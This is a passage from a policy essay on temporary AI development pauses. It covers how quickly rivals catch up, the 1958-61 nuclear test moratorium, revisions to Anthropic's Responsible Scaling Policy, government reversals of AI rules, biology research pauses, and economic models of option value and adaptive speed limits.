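A rival with much less computing power can catch up with a developer that has stopped, because better training methods reduce the computing power it needs. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power, its methods must become ten times as efficient:

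time to parity = halving time × log₂(10) = 8 × 3.32 ≈ 27 months

Carlsmith rounds this to a little over two years. A rival with a hundredth of the computing power would need about four and a half years. He uses "parity" to mean that the rival can match the model at which the leader stopped. The leader would still have more computing power and could move ahead again if it resumed development.

The halving time is quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. Amodei guessed in a January 2025 essay on export controls that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, a halving time of six months. Efficiency may be improving faster now that AI does more of the research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers more than efficiency, but the last row of the table shows what would happen if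 Ho and colleagues' central rate doubled.

| Halving time | Basis | Parity with a tenth of the computing power | Parity with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 47 months | 93 months |
| 8 months | Their central estimate | 27 months | 53 months |
| 6 months | Amodei's guess | 20 months | 40 months |
| 5 months | Fast end of their range | 17 months | 33 months |
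| 4 months | Twice their central rate (illustration) | 13 months | 27 months |

These figures all assume that the rival's computing power doesn't grow. If it doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a rival that started with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach parity in about 11 months at the central halving time, and in 9 to 14 months across Ho and colleagues' range. The AI Futures Project similarly allows a year for the leading country's nearest rival to catch up, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

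The rate of progress would probably change during a pause. A small developer now benefits from methods that larger ones publish and from copying their products. If the large developers stopped, it would progress more slowly because it would have to find more improvements itself, with far fewer chips for experiments. AI that can do research would speed up its progress, especially if the developer stole that AI or already had it.

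Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries could design limits on computing power that would hold for at least a few years. Such limits would have to tighten as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the group would have to shrink the largest training run it allows by about 65 percent a year to hold capability constant. After a few years, the limit would cover many ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten tried the most drastic restrictions on computing power in an online forecasting tool, and they moved the tool's date for the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world, from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

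A fixed limit on computing power can delay catch-up but can't prevent it indefinitely. Limits on the research itself would be much harder to enforce, because a few people with ordinary-looking computers can work on training methods in secret. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule this out frightening in itself.

### How large the leads are

The leading country is usually some months ahead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a 2025 analysis, the AI Futures Project put China three to six months behind. It later estimated the leading country's lead at four to eight months, a figure Gan cites. These ranges overlap too much to show whether the gap has widened.

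The AI Futures Project estimates that catching up would take a year, which is longer than its estimate of the lead. This may be because the lead is measured while the rival can still learn from a leader that is advancing. Once the leader stopped, the rival would have fewer new products to imitate and less help from published work. A leader that paused for only as long as its measured lead might therefore still be ahead when the pause ended, but counting on this would be risky.

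The gap in computing power between America and China also overstates how far behind China is. In its 2025 analysis, the AI Futures Project assumed that America had five times as much as China, but said that the amount going into a single project is what matters. At the time, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced computing power, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 percent. If China put more of its chips into one project, it could catch up much faster than its national total suggests.

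Companies in the same country have less time to pause before rivals catch up. If their leads are as short as Amodei says, a six-week delay like Anthropic's could use up much of a company's lead. But it is too early to tell whether rivals have gained from that delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. The release was therefore not a result of the announcement.

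A rival may also choose not to take advantage of a pause. Carlsmith gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have reason to rush too, because it's safer for you to get there first. But if it holds back, rushing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so you are better off holding back too. Either outcome is stable once established, and which one the countries reach depends largely on what each expects the other to do. This gives them a reason to make their pauses visible, though a government that thinks the risk is small could still rush even if it can see that the other has paused.

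### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried something similar with nuclear weapons. They opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and stopped testing at about the same time, although the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. No treaty required them to stop. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the pause continued.

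The moratorium on nuclear testing ended suddenly on 30 August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced during the Berlin crisis that it would test again. It resumed two days later and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. The Soviet Union must have prepared its series well before the announcement, so for several months it had a clear advantage over the United States, which had prepared less.

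Published tallies differ slightly, but the usual figures are:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 | 178 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 50 |

Testing clearly jumped after the pause, but whether the jump made up for all the missed tests depends on how many there would have been without the pause. From 1959 to 1962 the four countries carried out 252 tests, an average of 63 a year. That is more than in 1957 but only about half as many as in 1958. The 1958 figure is a poor guide to the normal rate because governments hurried to complete tests before the moratorium began. If 1957 is the better guide, testing had fully caught up by the end of 1962.

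France was outside the agreement and carried out its first nuclear test in February 1960. It did not overtake any of the countries that had paused, but the Soviet Union cited the French tests as one of its reasons for resuming. An outsider can therefore help end a pause long before it catches up with the participants.

In August 1963 the same three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The moratorium may have helped bring about the treaty, because the talks that began with it gave the governments years to work through the technical questions. But the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and public alarm about radioactive fallout were probably more important. The treaty allowed underground tests because the signatories could not agree on how to verify a ban on them, and they carried out hundreds more. The treaty greatly reduced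 fallout but did not stop weapons development.

The treaty also complicates Barnett's use of the ban on aboveground tests as an example of a temporary measure that became permanent. The temporary moratorium collapsed after less than three years, and the ban that lasted was a separate treaty that the signatories intended from the start to be of unlimited duration.

In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe thought nuclear history showed that an AI pause was impossible, since many countries had built the bomb anyway. David Manheim replied that arms treaties had succeeded in part and that fewer countries had nuclear weapons because of cooperation. By the end, Monroe had persuaded Manheim that a full moratorium on AI would be harder than Manheim had argued from the nuclear case.

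An AI pause might be harder to sustain than the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing. Only three governments had nuclear weapons then, and they controlled all the testing, whereas many private companies develop AI and earn money from each new model. The nuclear powers also didn't face an input that doubled every six months and became available to newcomers. But a government that tested a bomb mostly feared its rival's bombs, while a government that thinks it could lose control of AI also has reason to fear its own systems. That could make an AI pause more stable than the moratorium, provided governments believe in the danger.

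The moratorium also covered only testing, so factories kept producing weapons of existing designs, and the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. A training pause has the same gap if the developer keeps running its existing models on more and more chips.

Verification is the largest difference. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, so each side knew almost at once when the moratorium had ended. A very large training run needs a data centre that inspectors could find, but research on better training methods doesn't. For that research, Carlsmith suggests a less encouraging parallel, the international ban on biological weapons. That ban had no effective means of verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

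## How often are AI safety commitments reversed, and what makes them last?

An AI company can drop a safety commitment openly by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas the Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons in secret. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause under certain conditions and withdrew the promise in February 2026.

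### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic adapted from the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each level required stricter security and safeguards than the one before. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build models before it could put in place the protections their level required. The one exception it foresaw was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, in which it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

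Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. If a test showed that a model was close to the next level, training would stop until the company had defined that level and put the required security measures in place. But from the beginning, Anthropic itself judged whether it could restart. If it decided that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

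Anthropic widened the exception to its pledge before dropping the pledge itself. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, still contained the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

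Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, now include strong assurances that catastrophic risk is contained. An appendix still requires the company to delay in two situations.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
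|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever it cannot meet the safety requirements for a model's level | When it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close; or when all such competitors can show that they have contained the risk and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than theirs |
| When it may resume | When it has defined the next level and installed the security measures | When it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or has matched its competitors |
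| What releases it from the duty | An extreme emergency | In the first situation, the belief that it no longer has a significant lead |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would also need to know what its competitors are about to build, but they keep their newest models private. If leads between American companies are as short as Amodei says, the first duty will rarely apply for long.

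Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives several reasons for the change. The first is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research on the newest models. He also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's view of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige the company to stop, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that it had not.

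Karnofsky also expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that paused alone in that period would look alarmist and lose investors and recruits to its rivals. Finally, he thinks some of the old requirements were out of reach. Protecting a model's weights from the best-resourced states could take years, and he finds that staff work harder towards goals they can meet. Version 3.0 therefore requires a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months.

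Karnofsky (2024) anticipated these changes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He compared such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and keeps improving. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Anthropic has revised its framework often. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records four updates between April and July. But a revision can weaken a policy as easily as improve it, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of quality.

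Critics reply that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. A pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, while a report of high risk published alongside a product launch will probably attract little notice. Other companies may also take the change as permission to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. Many people also feel misled. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic had called the pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy.

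Williams and Freund share several of these worries, but came to view the update more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause alone, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

Karnofsky's point about distorted judgment is probably the strongest in favour of the change, because it applies even if a company's staff are entirely sincere. It is less clear that dropping the pledge was the right remedy. Any rule that attaches serious, unwelcome consequences to a finding gives people a reason to avoid making it. Another remedy is to let someone else make the finding, just as car manufacturers do not decide alone whether their cars pass emissions tests.

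Anthropic's change in February 2026 was a reversal in the sense that it withdrew a protection while the danger it was meant for remained. No pause was in force at the time, so Anthropic did not resume paused work. Part of the benefit survived outside the document. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union drew on them when they wrote their laws.

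Nine months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, although it no longer had a general pledge to pause. A company can therefore show more restraint than it has promised. It can also drift away from a promise that is still formally in force. Wildeford recalls in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, after its employees protested against a military project. In 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, which suggested a return to national security work, and in 2025 it removed the promise. Predicting what a company will do therefore requires watching its conduct as well as its policy.

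### An order revoked and a law postponed

Governments have also reversed AI safety policies. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not claim that the risks it addressed had been resolved.

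The reporting duty ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but had not finished it. Other effects of the order survived. The department had set up an AI Safety Institute within days of the order, and the new administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center reviewed Anthropic's safeguards before the government lifted its ban on Fable 5 in 2026. California's legislators used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations in their 2025 law on frontier models. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers whom the order had required them to appoint. A president could cancel the order with a signature, but he had no such power over a state law, and his administration found the institute's staff and work useful.

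The European Union postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems instead of revoking them. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the providers of these systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

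The delay happened mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European Commission had at first wanted the duties to begin once the standards were available, or on the later dates if the standards were still not ready, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but legislators have already moved a date once because standards were late and could do so again.

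The delayed duties had not yet taken effect, so job applicants and borrowers lost no existing protection, but they will wait 16 months longer for the protection these duties would provide. The rest of the law survived, including its bans on practices such as social scoring (in force since February 2025) and its duties for developers of general-purpose models (in force since August 2025). Companies that prepared for the original date can keep the records and controls they built, but those that waited saved money and may wait again next time.

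### What the existing studies measured

These cases are well known partly because something went wrong, so they provide little evidence about how often commitments fail. Estimating the reversal rate properly requires a list of commitments that somebody drew up before knowing the outcomes. Two studies come closest to providing one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed eight commitments under President Biden, including commitments to test models before release and protect their weights. It scored the companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

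A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a breach. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so compliance with the security commitment may be higher than the scores suggest. The study also covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether a company with a low score stopped complying or never started, or how long one with a high score will continue.

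In *Persistence in Policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff followed more than 800 policies that American states had put to a close referendum since 1900. A proposal that gets 51 percent of the vote is much like one that gets 49 percent, so later differences between the two groups are mostly due to the result itself. He found that passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

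That number is the difference between two groups, not a survival rate. For example, if 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force 40 years later, and 40 percent of those that narrowly failed had since been enacted and were also in force, the difference would be 40 points. Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to fading attention. After a vote, people move on to other questions, and few want to reopen an old one. He found similar persistence in US congressional legislation and in referendums abroad.

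This is encouraging for people who want to turn safety measures into law, but it doesn't apply to a company's pause. A state law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas most pauses expire automatically or end when a few executives decide to end them. Public attention to AI has also been growing, and competitors often give a company new reasons to reconsider.

Researchers could calculate a reversal rate from the pauses themselves if they knew what condition each company set before it stopped and whether it had met that condition when it restarted. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly described their conditions in general terms and judged privately whether they had met them, so outsiders cannot tell which pauses were reversed. There are also very few cases. Even if five pauses had all ended with their conditions met, that record could not rule out a true reversal rate of nearly half.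 At a rate of 45 percent, five pauses in a row would still end without a reversal about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the five pauses are independent. Pauses from only two companies may not be, in which case the record would be even weaker evidence.

### Why a sensible promise becomes hard to keep

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when it is made but not when it is due to be carried out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain. It announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But if people build anyway, the government will want to protect them, and because they expect this, they build.

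A promise to pause has the same structure. Suppose, for illustration, that the promise brings a developer 3 units of benefit in public trust, recruits and goodwill from regulators, and that there is a 20 percent chance the developer will have to pause and lose 10 units. The expected loss is 2 units, so the promise is worth making. If a dangerous model then triggers the promised pause, the developer has already received most of the 3 units and faces a certain loss of 10 from pausing. It will keep its word only if breaking the promise would do it more than 10 units of harm, whether through lost trust, fines or danger to itself.

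The developer also probably stands to lose more by pausing at that moment than it expected. The model that triggers the pause is its most capable, and so probably its most valuable. Rivals with similar methods are unlikely to be far behind. Wildeford describes this pressure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all companies would be better off if they were all careful, but each gains by being a little less careful than the rest.

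The pressure can also affect small details. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed the security requirement for its third safety level so that it no longer required protection against certain sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level to a model for the first time. The change may have been reasonable, since Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the requirement covered and that the stricter reading was unrealistic in the time available. But the disagreement could stay unresolved for more than a year while the level did not apply to any model, and the company then chose the reading it could meet.

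Some withdrawn promises reflect learning rather than time inconsistency. A developer that learns a commitment was a mistake ought to change it. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, because a company that finds a promise too burdensome will also say that it has learned something. Karnofsky says he pressed for version 3.0 from February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it and before any pause was due, which is some evidence that learning played a part. But he also expected that the old policy might require a pause within about two years, so he could already foresee the burden of keeping it.

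### Conditions and gradual limits

A commitment should last longer if it is easier to keep or more damaging to break. An if-then commitment is easier to keep at first because it doesn't require safeguards until a model has the dangerous capability. According to the Carnegie Endowment's primer, it can also win support from people who disagree about when that will happen. Those who think the capability is close expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it is far away expect developers to do little more than run tests for now.

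Much of the benefit of an if-then commitment can come before its condition is met. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic made its models far harder to misuse for weapons than it otherwise would have, because this was a goal in its policy and many teams had to cooperate to reach it. Those protections remain even though Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause. Such a commitment may therefore work quite well as a deadline for building safeguards, even if nobody can count on the developer to pause.

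The weakness of a conditional commitment is that the developer bears all of the cost at once, when the condition is met. An early warning gives the developer more time, and Anthropic designed its first tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. But the danger is hardest to demonstrate when the warning comes early, and a company will find it difficult to justify a long pause to its investors just because a model has entered the safety margin.

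Limits that tighten as capability rises impose a developer's losses in stages. OpenAI's original framework barred the release of a model with "high" risk but let researchers keep developing it under stronger security. It stopped development only at "critical" risk. A developer that crosses the first threshold loses some sales but keeps its research, so it has less reason to deny crossing it. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 was similarly gradual.

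Gradual limits still leave developers under pressure from less careful rivals, however. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Announcing a change is more honest than making it silently, but the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

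### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

A company that sets its own condition for restarting and also judges whether it has met that condition can reinterpret it under pressure. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company stopped at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its November training run or will see the rescheduled run begin. One partial check is that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. That makes it more credible that the company moved the date, but doesn't help anyone judge whether its safeguards are ready.

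Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to submit a risk report to at least one independent reviewer if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed important information from the public version. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and publishes an assessment, usually within 30 days. The assessment can embarrass the company, but the reviewer can't stop it from going ahead. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, must approve the report if the company justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose.

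A public authority that can block an AI system offers stronger protection, as in the temporary bans on ChatGPT in Italy and on Fable 5 in the United States. The US ban also shows the danger of this power, because the government may have imposed it on weak evidence. Such an authority has to understand the technology well enough to make the right decisions, and it has to explain them so that others can correct its mistakes. According to WPXI, Amodei has proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, which would help an authority understand the technology.

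Whether a commitment lasts also depends on what happens if nobody makes a decision. The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 would have expired unless somebody extended it. If a restriction instead continues by default until those who want to lift it show that the condition for doing so has been met, delay or disagreement leaves it in place. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that such defaults have a strong effect once a measure is law.

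Legislators can still override a default, as they did in the European Union. The duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun automatically on 2 August 2026, but legislators acted six days before the deadline to prevent this. Extending restrictions by default also makes it more likely that a temporary ban will never end, as Barnett fears. A reasonable compromise is to set dates on which an outside body must review the restriction and publish its reasons. The restriction would stay in force if the review were late.

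### Law in place of pledges

A law that binds all developers penalizes those who break it, and complying puts a developer at less of a disadvantage because its rivals have to stop too. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic dropped its pledge because acting alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, then by its own logic it should campaign harder for rules that apply to everyone.

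Amodei moved in this direction in November 2026, when he proposed mandatory testing and a block on training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. He also wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on the blog thezvi, he regards his proposals as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

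The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic has imposed on itself. One would expect this from time inconsistency, since a company can accept a longer delay if its competitors have to accept it too. If a model remained a developer's newest for six months, for example, the developer could use it for research on stronger models for only three or four of those months.

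The rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety from its own 14-day wait, and the company decides which work is exempt, which Tech Trenches objects to. Under a statute, someone else would have to make that decision about work inside laboratories, where the same experiment can serve both exempt and non-exempt purposes. A developer could also keep using a slightly older model during the wait, which would make the rule less of a burden but also less effective.

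Voluntary commitments can still lead to laws. Wildeford cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices that regulators later made compulsory, and argues that legislators can write better rules once companies have shown what works. He warns, though, that aviation had decades for this process and AI may have only a few years. A commitment can also gain some legal force without a new statute. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what similar companies do, so a precaution that most developers have adopted may become the standard for all of them.

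### Two pauses in biology that became standing rules

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its danger, while the most hazardous experiments should wait.

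The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited six kinds of experiment. Laboratories that broke the guidelines could lose their funding, and companies generally followed them voluntarily. As researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not occur, the NIH relaxed the guidelines repeatedly, beginning in 1979. Most ordinary experiments are now exempt or need only basic precautions, but local biosafety committees still apply the guidelines.

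The relaxation was not a reversal, because Berg's group had asked for a delay until scientists understood the hazards better, and they did. It probably also helped the rules survive, because laboratories had little reason to fight guidelines that became less burdensome as the evidence improved. An AI rule could be relaxed in the same way if developers can show over time that a kind of model is safe, but a rule that has to become stricter with every new generation of models will face more resistance each year.

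The second pause covered gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a policy for such research. It stopped 21 projects, although the NIH later allowed ten to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it began requiring expert review of the riskiest proposals before funding them.

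The condition for ending the pause was met, but the rule that replaced it was narrow. Only a handful of projects went through the review, and critics complained that its definition left out too much dangerous work and that the reviewers deliberated in private. In 2024 the government published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and to pause funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again until they had done so.

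In both pauses, one government agency paid for much of the research and could withhold the money. AI companies raise their own money, so a government would need another means of control, such as restricting access to chips or the right to sell to the public. The later history of the gain-of-function rules also fits Freitas-Groff's explanation of why policies persist. The public largely overlooked the review system until the Covid-19 pandemic, when arguments over the origin of the virus brought attention back to it and politicians of both parties began to demand a replacement.

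## When is a temporary measure better than a permanent restriction?

Paul Berg's group asked for a delay in 1974 because its members expected to soon understand the dangers of recombinant DNA better. That year, economists published two papers that explain why such a delay can be worthwhile even if nobody knows what they will learn from it.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Development can't be undone, so preserving the land for now keeps both choices open. People may learn in the meantime that the land is worth more untouched, which gives preservation an option value that a comparison of average benefits leaves out. Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace uncertain outcomes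 with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The argument holds even for people who don't mind taking risks. It requires only that one of the choices is irreversible and that useful information will arrive in time to affect the decision.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, an AI system is dangerous with probability 0.3. If the developer goes ahead, society gains 50 from a safe system and loses 100 from a dangerous one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. A permanent ban yields 0. With a pause, society loses 5 but learns whether the system is dangerous. The developer then goes ahead only if it is safe, so the expected value of a pause is 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30.

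Going ahead looks favourable on average, but pausing is worth 25 more because it avoids the possible loss of 100 and keeps the possible gain of 50. The ban avoids the same loss but gives up a system that is probably safe.

This advantage disappears if the developer learns nothing during the pause. The developer then faces the same gamble afterwards, which is worth 5, but has lost 5 by waiting. The pause is therefore worth 0, which is no better than a ban and worse than going ahead at once.

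A real pause would probably produce evidence that is useful but sometimes wrong. In the table, an 80 percent accurate test correctly identifies 80 percent of dangerous systems and 80 percent of safe ones.

| Version of the example | Go ahead now | Permanent ban | Pause, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause reveals the truth | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Pause yields a test that is 80 percent accurate | 5 | 0 | 17 |
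| Pause teaches nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of danger is 0.03, and pause reveals the truth | 45.5 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Possible loss is 10,000, and the test is 99 percent accurate | −2,965 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Possible loss is 10,000, and the test is 99.9 percent accurate | −2,965 | 0 | 27 |

With the original figures, the test only has to be about 62 percent accurate for the pause to beat going ahead. If the possible loss is 10,000, a ban is slightly better than the pause even when the test is 99 percent accurate, because the few dangerous systems it misses still cause an average loss of 30. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the pause is again much better.

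The choice between a pause and a ban therefore depends on how good the evidence can become relative to the possible loss. If researchers could reach 99.9 percent with more time, a longer pause would be better than a ban. If they could never get beyond 99 percent, they would have no reason to lift the restriction.

### Limits that change with the evidence

Information is especially valuable when a small difference in the danger would change the decision. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, provides an example. He considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. Society should continue using it as long as:

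yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

Jones values a year of an average American's life at about six years of consumption. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the left side is 6 percent and society should continue. At 2 percent, it is 12 percent and society should stop at once. He made up both risks, and real estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1 percent from 2 percent.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, so even if using the AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction per year, society should eventually stop using it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should use the AI for the equivalent of 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the benefit of extra wealth fades faster, as economists often assume, the limit falls to 4.5 years and the total risk to 4 percent.

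Nobody in this model learns anything about the danger. By Jones's formulas, a society that used the AI for 40 years would raise its expected welfare by about 12 percent if the yearly risk were 1 percent, but lower it by about 25 percent if the risk were 2 percent. The society would therefore benefit from finding out which risk it faces before it starts using the AI.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a new technology's harm over time. In the model, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it could also do more harm. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the paper's conclusion as tentative and reports that the best policy in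 the model may combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions in particular sectors. The model supports slow adoption rather than a complete stop.

A regulator must also deal with developers who know more than it does and gain more from continuing. In the worked example, suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the loss of 100. It would continue unless the probability of danger were above 71 percent, whereas society should stop at 33 percent. If the probability is between those figures, the developer may sincerely think the project is worthwhile even though it should stop.

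A developer's optimism about safety can grow simply because no disaster has happened yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this "weak optimism" in *Robust Technology Regulation*, and an ordinary tax on research may not stop it. They recommend a hard quota, an absolute limit on how far development may go, with no extra tax on each step below it. The developer can still stop earlier if it receives bad news, but it can't go past the limit, however optimistic it is. The regulator should move the quota when its own beliefs about safety change, so it needs enough expertise to form those beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that such a policy doesn't mean holding up progress forever.

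*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to two ways of learning. People can learn by scaling a technology up or by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. The best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit, where the regulator caps how much the technology may grow in each period and revises the cap as it learns. A developer may go slower than the cap. If a company that gains more than society from growth still holds back, it has probably learned something that would make society hold back too.

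The speed limit gives the best guaranteed result whatever the developer privately knows, and across a wide range of preferences it might have. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later, because the limit at each date is what the regulator would choose given the evidence so far. It therefore avoids the time inconsistency that makes companies' pledges to pause hard to keep.

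This result assumes that the regulator's aims never change. A new government may have different aims, as when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI. The model also assumes a single developer, no foreign rival, and a regulator that can fully enforce the cap.

A limit that keeps changing can also discourage investment, because companies can't predict the rules as they could if the limit were permanent. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

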